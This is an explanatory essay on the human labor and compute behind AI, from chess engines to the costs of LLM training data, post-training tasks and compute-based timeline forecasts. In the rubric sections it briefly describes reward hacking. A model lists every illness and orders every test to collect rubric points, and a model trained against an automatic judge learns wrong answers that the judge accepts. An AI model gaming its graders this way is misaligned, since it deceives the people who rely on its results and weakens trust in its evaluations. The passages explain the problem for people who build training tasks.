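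The compute behind these networks is hard to count. In its 2021 note on version 14, the Stockfish team mentioned a tool that trains a good network in a couple of hours on graphics chips. At 10¹³ operations a second, two hours come to about 7 × 10¹⁶ operations, or 1/200,000 of AlphaZero's training run. But the network learned from billions of positions that Stockfish had scored and billions more from Leela Chess Zero, a volunteer project built on AlphaZero's method. Most of the compute went into producing this data, just as most of the labor in the pneumonia example went into the doctors' diagnoses.

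| | Deep Blue (1997) | Stockfish 8 (2016) | AlphaZero (2018) | Stockfish 14 (2021) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the evaluation | Engineers and grandmasters | Volunteers, with test games | Self-play | Positions scored by Leela and Stockfish |
| Labor | About 18 person-years for three engineers | No count | 13 authors, hours unknown | No count |
| Compute to build | No count, probably small | No count for the test games | Up to 1.5 × 10²² operations for one run | About 10¹⁷ operations for a network; no count for the data |
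| Positions searched per second | 200 million | 60 million | 60,000 | Depends on the user's computer |

Of the four programs in the table, only Stockfish 8 and AlphaZero, which were 52 Elo points apart, are close to an equal-performance curve. The other two are at quite different levels of strength. Stockfish 14 was at least 400 points stronger than Stockfish 7, from early 2016, or about 80 points a year. AlphaZero's lead was therefore worth about eight months of Stockfish's progress at that rate, although AlphaZero also beat a development version from January 2018 by a large margin.

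### The falling price of compute

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) uses chess as its first example. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argues that researchers usually plan as if the computation available to them were fixed, in which case adding human knowledge would be one of the few ways to improve a program. But the price of computation keeps falling, and over slightly more than the length of a typical project, researchers can afford far more of it. Search and learning can use the extra computation. Hand-written knowledge helps at first but then stops helping, and it often makes a program more complicated and harder to scale up. People keep adding it partly because they enjoy seeing their own understanding at work.

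This is a claim about prices, so its timing can be estimated with the cost formula from the first section. At 10¹² operations per dollar, the hypothetical System B cost about ten times as much as the hand-written System A. If the price of compute halves every two years, System B catches up in about seven years, and a team that expects its program to last longer than that should consider building System B. If System B cost a million times as much, catching up would take forty years. The choice therefore depends on the size of the gap and on whether the price keeps falling at the same pace.

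Michael Nielsen, a physicist and writer, objects that Sutton's word "ultimately" could mean five years or a hundred. He also disagrees with Sutton's description of Deep Blue's victory as massive search beating methods built on human understanding of chess. Nielsen agrees about the search, but he points to the program's 8,000 features and calls it a hybrid. Hsu's team gave up some speed to fit more chess knowledge on the chips, which supports Nielsen's view. Nobody seems to have measured how Deep Blue would have played at full speed with a simple evaluation, so the credit cannot be divided exactly between search and knowledge.

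Nielsen guesses that a program like AlphaZero would have lost badly to Deep Blue in 1997, though he admits that he has no evidence. The size of AlphaZero's training run is some evidence for his guess. The fastest supercomputer of 1997 did about 10¹² operations a second, and would have needed about 475 years to complete the run. Even a run a hundred times smaller would have taken nearly five years. Hand-written knowledge was the only practical way to build a good evaluation at the time, and it remained competitive for much longer than Sutton's essay implies. The blog Chess for All Ages (2020) noted that Stockfish 11, whose evaluation was still hand-written, had recently beaten Leela in a leading computer championship, more than two years after AlphaZero appeared.

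Later events fit Sutton's argument better. Chess programmers had worked on hand-written evaluation for decades, but within about three years a learned network had made it useless to Stockfish. Leela Chess Zero's developers wrote in a half-joking blog post that almost all the top programs had adopted networks of this kind.

Drew Breunig's essay *Does the Bitter Lesson Have Limits* (2025) nevertheless uses Stockfish as a counterexample. Stockfish overtook Leela with a network hundreds of times smaller, because its search was more efficient, and it runs on a phone. Breunig is right that a larger network would have been a mistake for a program that people run on their own computers, where each use takes compute. But the size of the finished network is a poor measure of the compute behind it, since Stockfish 14 was trained partly on Leela's positions. Stockfish also relies on search and learning,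 the two methods Sutton recommends. The hand-written rules that guide its search are mainly what remains of the older approach.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton that learned systems also contain a good deal of human ingenuity. Nielsen objects more broadly that both sides choose their examples from problems that people find hard to write rules for. Arithmetic, by contrast, has simple rules, so nobody trains a neural network to replace a pocket calculator. He argues that better algorithms based on human understanding have brought far more progress in factoring large numbers than faster computers have.

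## The human labor inside large language models

AlphaZero could produce its own training games because the rules of chess determine who has won. No comparable rules determine whether a letter is well written or a diagnosis is sensible, so large language models, the systems behind chatbots, have to learn this from people. Developers first train the models to predict the next token in trillions of words of text, a stage called pretraining. In post-training, they train the models further on much smaller collections of examples and exercises.

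Four kinds of human labor go into a large language model. People wrote the pretraining text, nearly always for their own reasons. Laboratories pay others to write or label examples. Experts design exercises and the rules for scoring them, and the laboratory's own researchers design the model and run the training. Learning seems to require little expert labor mainly when the work of writing the pretraining text is not counted.

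### Pricing the text

Kandpal and Raffel (2025), in *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, asked what it would cost to hire people to write a model's training text from scratch. They chose assumptions that would keep the answer low. Their imaginary writers type 30 words a minute without stopping to think, and earn $3.85 an hour, the median of the minimum wages in 167 countries. An hour produces 1,800 words, so

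cost = words × $3.85 / 1,800

or $2.14 per thousand words. A 70,000-word novel costs $150. At this speed their own paper would have taken two hours to write, and they note that it took considerably longer.

Researchers priced the text used to train 64 language models released between 2016 and 2024 and compared it with the cost of training each one. They estimated the training cost with a method by Cottier and colleagues that adds up chip wear, electricity and, for a few models, staff pay. The text's estimated price was higher than the training cost for every model, generally by 10 to 1,000 times. The ratio was 300 for GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, and 6,000 for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was unusually cheap to train.

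Several recent training datasets have estimated labor costs above $10 billion each. At $3.85 an hour, $10 billion pays for 2.6 billion hours of work, or 1.3 million person-years. By this estimate, a modern language model draws on about 650 times as much human work as Cyc, which took 2,000 person-years, although the model's developers hired almost none of the people who did that work.

The ratio changes in proportion to each assumption, so its sensitivity is easy to calculate. The table shows the results for GPT-4, though the last two rows are guesses.

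| Change to the assumptions | Cost of GPT-4's text divided by cost of training |
|---|---|
| None | 300 |
| Writers earn the American minimum wage, $7.25 | 565 |
| Writers manage 7.5 words a minute | 1,200 |
| Every word costs as much as in the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* | about 110,000 |
| Only a tenth of the text is needed | 30 |
| Experiments and failed runs make the compute bill ten times as large | 30 |

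The encyclopedia row uses Kandpal and Raffel's own check of their formula, which puts the cost of 40 million words of Britannica at $85,560. But the 15th edition cost $32 million before printing, or 80 cents a word. The row for a tenth of the text is also plausible. Kandpal and Raffel cite an experiment by Muennighoff and colleagues in which a model was trained on the same text four times with little loss of quality, and other experiments in which filtering left a small, good subset. Even if the last two rows both hold at once, the text still costs three times as much as the compute.

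Growth in compute will not soon close the gap. Kandpal and Raffel cite trends in which training datasets double in size every eight months and the cost of training doubles every nine. At those rates, the ratio of dataset size to training cost would rise by about 12% a year.

### The objection that old text is free

No laboratory has paid the estimated cost of writing its training text. The text already existed, and copying doesn't use it up, so any number of models can learn from the same page. If all 64 models had split the cost of GPT-4's text equally, GPT-4's ratio of text cost to training cost would drop from 300 to about 5. Kandpal and Raffel also describe a moral objection to paying the writers. When a software engineer reads a blog post about a programming language, makes the company's product much faster and wins a promotion, nobody thinks the engineer owes the blogger a share of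 the raise.

The objection is right for a laboratory deciding how to build its next model, because the text has already been written, just as the hospital in the pneumonia example had already paid its doctors for their diagnoses. But learning may still need a lot of human work. Text is free only where many people have already written it. A developer who wants a model to work in a language with few written records, or to follow an office procedure that nobody has documented, has to pay somebody to produce the examples. Lenat faced a similar shortage in 1984, when there was no web to copy.

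The text may not stay free, either. Reddit and The Atlantic, among others, have sold access to their text, and American courts have not settled how far copyright law lets companies train on text without permission. Kandpal and Raffel estimated that paying even this low rate for training text would have taken more than a tenth of a year's revenue at eight of the ten companies they studied, and all of it at three. They suggest paying royalties instead of paying in advance, which would make the text a cost of using the model rather than a cost of building it.

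### Tasks and graders made to order

Post-training needs examples that the web does not supply. In one common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, and training steers the model toward answers they would rate highly. The raters judge cases without having to explain their judgments, which is close to what Michie wanted from experts in the 1980s.

Since OpenAI released its o1 model in 2024, laboratories have also relied heavily on automatically scored exercises. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people in this trade for a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI. A developer builds an environment in which the model can act, such as an imitation of a spreadsheet program. Each task has an instruction, such as totaling revenue by region, and a grader that scores the result. The model attempts the task many times, and training makes it more likely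 to reuse the strategies from its successful attempts.

If the task is to fix a bug, the grader can run the software's tests. A legal memo has no such tests, so the grader is often another language model with a rubric, a written list of what a good answer should and should not contain.

The interviewees mostly put the price of a task at $200 to $2,000. Rare software tasks reach $20,000, and customers pay four or five times as much for exclusive use of what they buy. An imitation website costs about $20,000, and a faithful copy of a complex product like the messaging program Slack can cost $300,000. Mechanize, a company that builds such tasks, estimates that a laboratory spends about $2,400 on compute to train with each one. At $200 to $2,000 a task, the task therefore accounts for 8% to 45% of the combined cost, excluding the environment.

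If the task is bad, most of the $2,400 is wasted. Labor and compute are complements here. More of one makes the other more valuable, so a laboratory with more chips wants more good tasks. An essay on the economics site Econlib makes the same argument about AI development as a whole. According to the essay, Sutton's advice to rely on computation still holds up well, but people now use their insight to steer systems that learn rather than to write down intelligence.

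### How a rubric resembles a rule base

Suppose a doctor writes a task about a 78-year-old who has no fever, takes 28 breaths a minute and has been confused since yesterday. The rubric gives 4 points for suspecting pneumonia despite the normal temperature, 3 for ordering a chest X-ray and 2 for checking blood oxygen. One attempt by the model does the first two and gets 7 points. Another lists forty illnesses and orders every test in the hospital, earning all 9 points. Training on these scores would teach the model to order every test. The doctor therefore adds a 5-point penalty for ordering tests without a reason, which lowers the second attempt's score to 4.

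This is recognizably knowledge engineering. The point about fever is the same exception the specialist remembered in the first section, and the doctor noticed the missing line only after seeing a bad answer, as Digital's experts did with XCON. Barber and Denain's interviewees said that writing tasks depends more on domain knowledge and skill at instructing models than on knowledge of machine learning. They said the most important mark of quality is robustness against reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing the task. One founder said checking for it takes "many many iterations".

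XCON's rules specified what the program did at each step, while a rubric describes only a good result and leaves the model to find a way to produce it. A language model does the grading, so the doctor can write the rubric in ordinary English instead of a formal language like CycL. Nobody consults the rubric after training. If the training works, the model can apply what it learned to patients no doctor wrote a task about, whereas XCON's rules could never extend to a new disk drive. Rubrics for different tasks also don't interfere with one another as XCON's rules did, so a hundred doctors can write them at once.

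But the learner actively searches for loopholes, which makes the rubric harder to get right than a rule. Tasks also wear out. Training compares attempts at the same task, so a task that the model always fails or always passes teaches it nothing. Interviewees wanted a pass rate of at least 2–3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. At 2.5%, the chance of at least one success in 64 attempts is

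1 − 0.975⁶⁴ ≈ 80%

and in 128 attempts it is 96%. Once the model passes about 70% of the time, a laboratory may drop the task and want a harder one. XCON's staff had to revise their rules because Digital's products changed. Task writers have to replace their work because it succeeded.

The old bottleneck has partly moved to management. According to one founder, finding experts is not especially hard, but supervising them and checking their work is. One worry is that contractors secretly use a language model to write the tasks.

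### What laboratories spend on people and on chips

Nobody publishes good totals for spending on human data. *Feeding the machine*, a December 2025 article in The Verge, reports rough estimates from investors and insiders that spending exceeded $10 billion that year, nearly all of it by about five companies. Will DePue's *A Stargate for Data* puts spending on outside suppliers at about $7 billion a year, excluding the laboratories' in-house work, which could account for the difference.

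Figures for individual suppliers are usually a little firmer, but those for Scale AI's 2024 revenue differ widely. Daniel Kang's *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs* quotes $870 million from Bloomberg, while the industry newsletter SemiAnalysis gives more than $1.4 billion. Mercor, which hires doctors, lawyers and researchers to train and test models, took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025. About 91% came from model developers, and about two-thirds of revenue goes to the contractors. These figures are from a document obtained by The Information and summarized by Zhidongxi, a Chinese technology site, in *The AI "Data Factory" Behind OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). Mercor's rival Handshake was taking in nearly $1 billion a year from the same business, according to Hornstein and Weinberg's *Handshake, Mercor Revenue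 Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI*.

Compute costs far more. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple the 2025 figure, which would be about $17 billion. Anthropic spent $18.8 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first nine months of 2026, according to the investment research firm Sacra, whose page *Anthropic* draws on the company's filing for its stock-market listing. In 2025 Anthropic discussed spending over $1 billion on training environments in the following year. That is about a twentieth of its compute and infrastructure spending, though the two periods overlap only in part.

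Kang estimates that human data for post-training costs more than the extra compute that post-training requires. This comparison leaves out pretraining, failed experiments and the cost of serving customers. Task prices suggest that the estimate could be true for a laboratory that buys expensive tasks for its sole use, but human data does not cost more than compute across the whole budget.

DePue expects spending on data to grow more than tenfold by 2030 and thinks laboratories should end up investing as much in data as in compute. Tenfold growth in four or five years is 60–80% a year. Epoch AI finds that compute spending is growing about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. If those rates continued, even briefly, the share of spending that goes to people would shrink while the amount paid to them rose. Brendan Foody, Mercor's chief executive, writes that demand for specialized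 knowledge "compounds" as models improve in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody 2026), which announced a $750 million investment in the company. Mercor's revenue supports this so far, but Foody's company sells expertise, so he has an interest in predicting that demand will keep growing.

### Labels written by models

A rubric saves labor because an expert writes it once and a model applies it thousands of times. A person who needs ten minutes to grade a 20,000-token attempt at a task would take nearly 11 hours to grade 64 of them, which would cost about $530 at $50 an hour. Sacra lists Anthropic's mid-priced model, Sonnet 5.5, at $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written. At those prices, the model could grade all 64 for $2.88 if it wrote 500 tokens about each.

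Models can also replace human raters in reinforcement learning from human feedback. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic published in 2022, people write a short list of principles. A model picks which of two answers to the same question fits a principle better, and developers train the next model on its choices. People still decide what counts as a good answer, but they write a few pages instead of making tens of thousands of separate judgments.

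With synthetic data, a model also writes the examples. Barber and Denain describe laboratories that collect a model's successful attempts at a task and use them as worked examples for further training. This method needs only one good attempt, whereas reinforcement learning needs a reliable grader and several attempts with different scores. One founder said laboratories behind the frontier tend to prefer this method because large-scale reinforcement learning is hard to set up.

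Synthetic text also changes Kandpal and Raffel's calculation. At Sonnet 5.5's price, a thousand words cost about 1.3 cents, 160 times less than the underpaid typists in their calculation would be paid. Replacing GPT-4's training text this way would cost about twice as much as training GPT-4 did, instead of 300 times as much. But this is circular, since Sonnet 5.5 can write the text only because its developers trained it on text that people wrote.

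Labels made by a model repeat that model's mistakes, and a model trained against an automatic judge can learn to give wrong answers that the judge accepts. People therefore have to check a sample of the labels and judgments. GPTKB 2.0's automatic judge agreed closely with people, but it was checking simple facts against web pages, and no model was being trained against it.

Even Mercor, which sells human expertise, says it spends three times as much on running AI models as on salaries, according to TrustList's *Mercor raises $750 million at a $20 billion valuation*. Those salaries presumably exclude contractors' pay. The company also expects its gross margin, the share of revenue left after direct costs, to rise from 33% in the second quarter of 2026 to 56% in 2030. Contractors could then receive at most 44% of revenue, compared with about two-thirds now. Some of the margin increase may come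 from selling to different customers.

### The researchers' own work

Early estimates of the staff cost of a model, such as those by Cottier and colleagues in 2024, multiplied typical salaries by the number of people named in the model's technical report. They covered a few models from before the current spending boom and are now mostly of historical interest. Company accounts are a better guide, and Epoch AI compiled the following figures for 2025, in millions of dollars.

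| | Anthropic, full year | MiniMax, January–September | Z.ai, January–June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute for research and training | 4,100 | 142 | 183 |
| Compute for serving customers | 2,700 | 38 | 9 |
| Staff | at most 2,900 | 48 | 72 |
| Other | included in staff | 86 | 48 |
| Staff as a share of the total | at most 30% | 15% | 23% |

The Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai had to publish detailed accounts when they went public in January 2026. Anthropic's figures come from press reports of its projections late in the year. Staff costs cover all employees, including salespeople, so the researchers' share is smaller than the table shows. At MiniMax and Z.ai, staff cost between a third and two-fifths as much as compute for research and training.

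OpenAI may have spent a larger share on people. It spent about $19 billion on research and development in 2025, according to The Energy Mag's *OpenAI’s Spending Reportedly Hit $34 Billion in 2025 as AI Race Intensified* (2026), which relays Financial Times reporting. Barber and Denain give a projection of $19 billion for research compute alone in 2026, about double the 2025 amount. If both figures are right, compute was about half of OpenAI's research spending in 2025, and the rest went to staff, data and other expenses.

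XCON's engineering cost about 20 times as much as its processor time, so the balance has clearly shifted toward compute. The amount of labor has still grown. If Anthropic's staff and other costs came to a million dollars per employee, including stock, the company used up to 2,900 person-years of labor in 2025, more than Cyc had used in four decades. Learning takes less labor for each job because one model does a great many different jobs, from translation to programming, and nobody has to interview experts again for each one.

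In *A Better Lesson* (2019), written a week after Sutton's essay appeared, Brooks objected to leaving this labor out. His main example was the convolutional network, the kind of neural network that had transformed image recognition. Its designers had it apply the same small pattern detectors at every position, which built in the knowledge that an object can appear anywhere in a picture. Brooks thought that learning this from examples would take many orders of magnitude more computation.

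Brooks also described a network for self-driving cars that mistook a stop sign with pieces of tape on it for a 45-mile-an-hour speed limit sign. People would not make this mistake, because they know that stop signs are red and can recognize red in different light. The network could learn this from more pictures, but people would have to collect and label them. Brooks called this "sleight of hand" because it only moved the human work. He wanted comparisons to count the total cost of a solution, including the electricity.

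Brooks was right about where the work went, and the market for tasks and rubrics is good evidence of that. His examples are weaker evidence of how much work there is. A few people designed the convolutional layer once, and thousands of projects reused that knowledge. Labeled pictures are closer to XCON's rules, because people have to produce them one at a time. AlphaZero slightly weakens his claim about computation, since it learned Go without the built-in symmetry that its predecessor used.

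Brooks also warned that learning everything from data was pushing the cost of AI beyond individuals and even large university departments, and he did not think progress could continue that way. Progress has continued so far, but the largest models do now cost more than either can afford. Anthropic now spends nearly $10 billion a quarter on compute and infrastructure.

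## Training-compute forecasts that leave out human effort

Brooks wanted researchers to count the total cost of an AI system. The best-known long-range forecasts of the 2020s have mostly counted compute, which is easier to measure than labor and has grown more steadily. Such a forecast starts with a guess at how many operations it would take to train some future system. The forecaster then projects how many operations the richest developers can pay for each year, and the forecast date is the first year they can afford enough.

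The most influential example is *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020), written for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk. TAI, or transformative AI, is AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

### From a brain to a date

No machine in 2020 could do what Cotra wanted to forecast, so she used the human brain as her example of a system that could. By her central estimate, a brain does the equivalent of about 10¹⁵ operations a second. She allowed a model ten times as many, mainly because the neural networks of 2020 seemed less refined than brains. Her formula for the compute needed to train one is

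training compute = *F* × *H* × (*K* × *P*^α)

*F* is the number of operations per subjective second (the processing that corresponds to one second of a person's experience), about 10¹⁶. *P* is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in the network. Typical networks used 1 to 100 operations per parameter for each input. To keep up with human speech and reactions, a model would have to process between one input every ten seconds and ten inputs a second, which works out to 0.1 to 1,000 operations per parameter per second. Cotra settled on about 30, which gives 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters. *K* and α describe how the number of training examples a network needs grows with its size.

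*H*, the effective horizon, is the amount of experience in one training example. A model learning to predict text gets feedback on every word, while one learning to run a company might wait years to find out whether a decision was good. Cotra considered values from one subjective second to several years plausible, and called *H* her biggest source of uncertainty. The median requirement ranges from about 10³¹ to 10³⁸ operations, depending on *H*. Even 10³¹ operations amount to 32 million years of experience at 10¹⁶ operations per second.

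Three of Ajeya Cotra's six hypotheses are the short, medium and long horizons. The lifetime anchor starts from the processing one brain does as a person grows up, about 6 × 10²³ operations over twenty years. The evolution anchor adds up the processing of all the nervous systems on the evolutionary path to humans, around 10⁴¹ operations. The genome anchor assumes a model needs only about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes. According to Epoch AI's summary, she spread 90% of her probability across the six hypotheses and kept 10% for the possibility that all of them are much too low.

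Cotra converted the number of operations required into a timeline by assuming that better algorithms would halve that number every two to three years, that computing would get cheaper and that developers would spend more. The Astral Codex Ten post *Biological Anchors* reports that she estimated a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

### What "contemporary methods" takes for granted

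Cotra defined the training requirement as the computation "required to train a transformative model using contemporary ML methods", meaning the machine learning methods of 2020. Her forecast gives the probability that this amount is within reach of "some AI project" if algorithms, spending and prices follow a business-as-usual path.

The definition holds fixed what researchers know, but the resulting compute requirement doesn't include their work. It assumes that the project has enough skilled people, that they have time to get the training run working, and that somebody has produced suitable data. Those are large assumptions, because a run of 10³¹ operations would be about 30 million times larger than the one that produced GPT-3. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, describe how training breaks as networks and chip clusters grow, for example because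 the adjustments to the network become far too large or shrink to nothing. Much of the research on models has gone into removing such obstacles. If a fix for a problem that nobody had met in 2020 counts as a 2020 method, the requirement leaves out years of engineering. If it doesn't count, a run of that size might have failed.

Cotra's example of an automated customer-service agent also involves a lot of labor. A developer trains a model on text from the web, then on transcripts of real calls, and then on ratings of its answers by supervisors or customers. The formula covers the operations in every step, but not the work of taking the calls or rating the answers. She did think her model would overestimate the probability for dates around 2025, because datasets, testing or regulation could hold up a project that had enough compute.

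### Three ways to misread a count of operations

XCON configured 80,000 orders with at most 8 × 10¹³ operations, but engineers spent 50 person-years on its rules, which covered one narrow task. Cyc took about forty times as much labor and still had trouble with ordinary English. Symbolic systems need little compute because people have already done most of the work, so they are no evidence that far fewer than 10³¹ operations would be enough where people cannot write the knowledge down.

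Comparing the compute of two methods can also mislead, because the gap depends on how much work went into each program as well as on the method, as with the invented Systems A and B. AlphaZero's training took up to 1.5 × 10²² operations, while a programmer can write a chess evaluation with almost none. But Stockfish's volunteers had worked on their evaluation for years. If they had stopped halfway, Stockfish would have been weaker and a smaller training run could have matched it.

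The biological anchors contain a similar gap. The evolution anchor is about 10¹⁷ times the raw lifetime figure, and most of the difference is the computation that went into designing the brain. A child can learn from twenty years of experience because natural selection has already shaped the brain, and the lifetime figure leaves that process out. Researchers do the shaping for an artificial network, as Turing expected when he compared the experimenter's judgment to natural selection. How much of this extra computation their work can save depends largely on how much labor they put in.

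A single requirement also hides the equal-performance curve, because the compute required depends on how much labor a developer is willing to put in. Cotra discusses ways researchers could shorten a task's effective horizon. Today's rubrics probably help do this, because a model can earn points for each part of a legal memo without waiting to see who wins the case. If such work cut *H* from a month to an hour, the requirement would fall by a factor of 720 with no change in the size of the network.

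### What a tenfold saving does to the date

Suppose that a system takes 10³⁰ operations to train, that the largest developer can afford 10²⁷ this year, and that affordable compute grows fourfold a year. The developer has to wait for a thousandfold increase, which takes

ln 1,000 / ln 4 ≈ 5.0 years.

Now suppose that more labor cuts the requirement tenfold, to 10²⁹. A hundredfold increase is enough, and it takes 3.3 years. The date comes sooner by

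ln 10 / ln 4 ≈ 1.7 years.

How much sooner the date comes depends only on the saving and the growth rate, not on the size of the original gap. The table gives the difference in years.

| Labor cuts the requirement by a factor of | Compute doubles every year | Compute grows fourfold every year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| 100 | 6.6 | 3.3 |
| 10 million | 23.3 | 11.6 |

The last row is the distance between 10³¹ and 10³⁸ operations. A mistake about labor throws the forecast off by fewer years when compute grows quickly, so the forecast would be off by more years if a shortage of money or electricity slowed that growth.

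The research behind the tenfold saving also takes time. If it takes three years, it finishes just before the developer can afford the smaller run, and the developer saves the full 1.7 years. If it takes four years, the developer saves only one year. Research that takes five years or more saves no time, because by then the developer can afford the original run.

### Yudkowsky's attack

*Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021) argues, through an imaginary dialogue with a series of forecasters, that this whole approach is wrong. Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks the arrival date of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do what a human mind can, depends on how much compute is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much compute they would need at each level of knowledge. Available compute is easy to graph and knowledge is much harder, and he thinks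 people know almost nothing about how much compute each level of knowledge would require. Because knowledge and compute can substitute for each other, he sees no fixed requirement for a forecaster to find. He also thinks that estimates of the compute needed will usually be too high if they are based on today's methods, because knowledge seldom goes backward.

Yudkowsky's first example is a 1988 forecast by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who put the brain at 10¹³ operations a second and expected supercomputers to reach that speed, and strong AI to follow, around 2010. Supercomputers reached it in 2008, but strong AI did not follow. Yudkowsky compares this to forecasting from energy use. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would expect AI in the year a computer could first draw 20 watts. He thinks brains and AI systems use computation as differently as they use energy.

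Cotra's model did allow for better algorithms, by assuming that the compute needed for a task halves every two to three years. Yudkowsky objected that a steady rate does not fit the history. He calculated that it implies a roughly 50-fold gain between 2006 and 2021, so a team using 2006 methods could have matched any 2021 result with 50 times as much compute. But in 2006 researchers were only starting to learn how to train networks with several layers.

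Nobody seems to have run this test, but he is probably right about the result. Patel and Han think better model designs helped mainly by making larger amounts of compute usable at all. An old method may have a performance limit that no affordable amount of compute can overcome, and a halving time cannot reflect that.

Yudkowsky's own predictions were less accurate. He suspected that scaling up GPT-3's design would level off not far beyond GPT-3, but models descended from that design have gone much further, though with new stages of training. As an example of how costs might fall, he mentioned mixture of experts, a technique that trains a network in pieces, but said he did not expect it to succeed. Patel and Han now list it among the most important innovations, so he was right that a technique of this kind would emerge.

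### Karnofsky's reply

Holden Karnofsky, then one of Open Philanthropy's leaders, had already argued in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* that the method is useful for setting limits. In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Karnofsky (2021) used this point to answer Yudkowsky's criticism. He argued that by the time somebody can afford the brute-force route, somebody will probably have built transformative AI by that route or a cheaper one. He therefore treated the estimate as a soft upper bound on the date, which better knowledge can only bring forward. He quoted passages in which Cotra makes much the same point, including her remark that by about 2075 people would probably have found an entirely different path.

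He also thought Yudkowsky expected new methods too soon, since neural networks had produced most of the breakthroughs for nearly a decade. He found Moravec's forecast impressive compared with the common view at the time, that nothing of the sort would happen for ages.

The reply answers the objection that the method needs a fixed requirement. But an upper bound doesn't tell anyone how much earlier the date could be, and most readers wanted the date. Cotra preferred to treat the result as a rough central estimate, because she thought various delays offset the chance of finding routes that need less compute. That estimate now looks too late. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* credits her with foreseeing the AI boom but considers the 2050s no longer plausible, and puts most current estimates between the late 2020s and the 2040s.

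The bound also depends on people doing the work needed for brute force to succeed. One commenter on Karnofsky's reply thought that suitable training environments might be scarcer than compute. Another answered that a company spending $10 billion on one training run could, for a tenth as much, pay 2,000 professionals $100,000 a year each for five years to build them. Laboratories now do something close to this when they buy tasks and rubrics. This supports the second commenter's view that money can solve the problem, but it also adds a substantial labor bill to the cost of the brute-force route.

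### When compute is a fair proxy

A more practical defense of counting only compute is that it tracks total effort well enough if all developers use the same method and divide their budgets between people and chips in roughly the same way. Staff accounted for between 15% and 30% of spending at Anthropic, MiniMax and Z.ai in 2025, a fairly narrow range for such different companies. Under those conditions, a forecaster who extrapolates from one generation of language models to the next also implicitly extrapolates labor.

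Training compute becomes a worse proxy as the mix of compute and human effort changes. Compute spending at Anthropic is growing about fourfold a year, and no company can hire that fast for long. Forecasters usually account for other improvements with a separate term for algorithmic progress, as Cotra did. This term measures how much the compute needed for a given level of performance falls each year, and estimates of it differ widely.

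| What the estimate covers | Yearly gain | Time to halve the compute |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption in the 2020 biological anchors forecast | 1.3–1.4 times | 2–3 years |
| Image recognition at the level of a 2012 network | 1.7 times | 16 months |
| Linear programming, a standard optimization problem | 1.9 times | 13 months |
| Pretraining of small language models, 2019–2025 | 1.9 times | 13 months |
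| Released AI models, December 2025 estimate | 6 times | 4.6 months |

The second and third rows are evidence Cotra had in 2020, as quoted by Astral Codex Ten. She assumed slower progress than either row shows. The fourth row follows from Patel and Han's experiment. The last comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, in which Ho and colleagues (2025) put models that had taken different tests on one scale of ability and estimated how fast the compute needed for a given ability falls.

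If the compute requirement halves every two and a half years, it falls by a factor of about 5 over six years. If it falls sixfold every year, the total reduction is about 47,000-fold. The low-end requirement of 10³¹ operations would therefore fall by 2026 to 2 × 10³⁰ at the first rate or 2 × 10²⁶ at the second, and the latter is within the range of actual training runs. The forecast thus depends more on this rate than on most of the biological assumptions.

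The rates measure different things, which explains part of the spread. Ho and colleagues compared finished models, so their figure includes improvements in post-training. It may also be too high if some earlier models were inefficient for their time, because almost any successor would then look efficient. A technique's gain can also depend on scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example of a technique that saves 10% at 10²⁰ operations but makes training four times as efficient at 10²⁵. An experiment on small models would miss most of that gain.

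### Who pays for better algorithms

A trend line for algorithms makes the improvement look free. Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, went further and modeled where it comes from. Like Cotra, Davidson starts with a requirement in operations for a fixed state of knowledge. Developers meet it with effective compute, which is the number of operations multiplied by the efficiency of their algorithms. Efficiency rises with the total research done so far, and research combines people's labor with compute for experiments. In simplified form,

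efficiency = constant × (total research effort so far)^*r*

If *r* is 1, doubling all the research ever done halves the compute a system needs. A sixfold gain in one year would then require that year's research to be five times as large as all the research before it. Even if *r* is 2, total research would have to grow 2.4-fold in the year. If *r* is 1 and a field spends the same amount every year, its total research grows by only 10% in the eleventh year, and efficiency rises by about 10%. Rapid algorithmic progress thus depends on rapidly growing research budgets, and a forecaster who extends the trend assumes that they will keep growing.

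Labor and compute can replace each other in research too. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ labor^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Doubling the labor alone speeds up progress by a factor of 1.46. A company that lost half its research labor would need 2.3 times as much compute for experiments to keep its pace. This is an equal-performance curve with an elasticity of substitution of exactly 1, so enough of either input can make up for almost any shortage of the other. That seems too generous, since Tadepalli himself points out that researchers without compute cannot test their ideas, and that compute without researchers has nothing worth running. (The labor in the formula can come from people or from AI.)

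Some evidence suggests that ideas are often scarcer than compute. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) covers 36 innovations used in two large language models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers could have developed about half of them with only eight high-end chips. Among the innovations that used a lot of compute, the amount used doubled every year.

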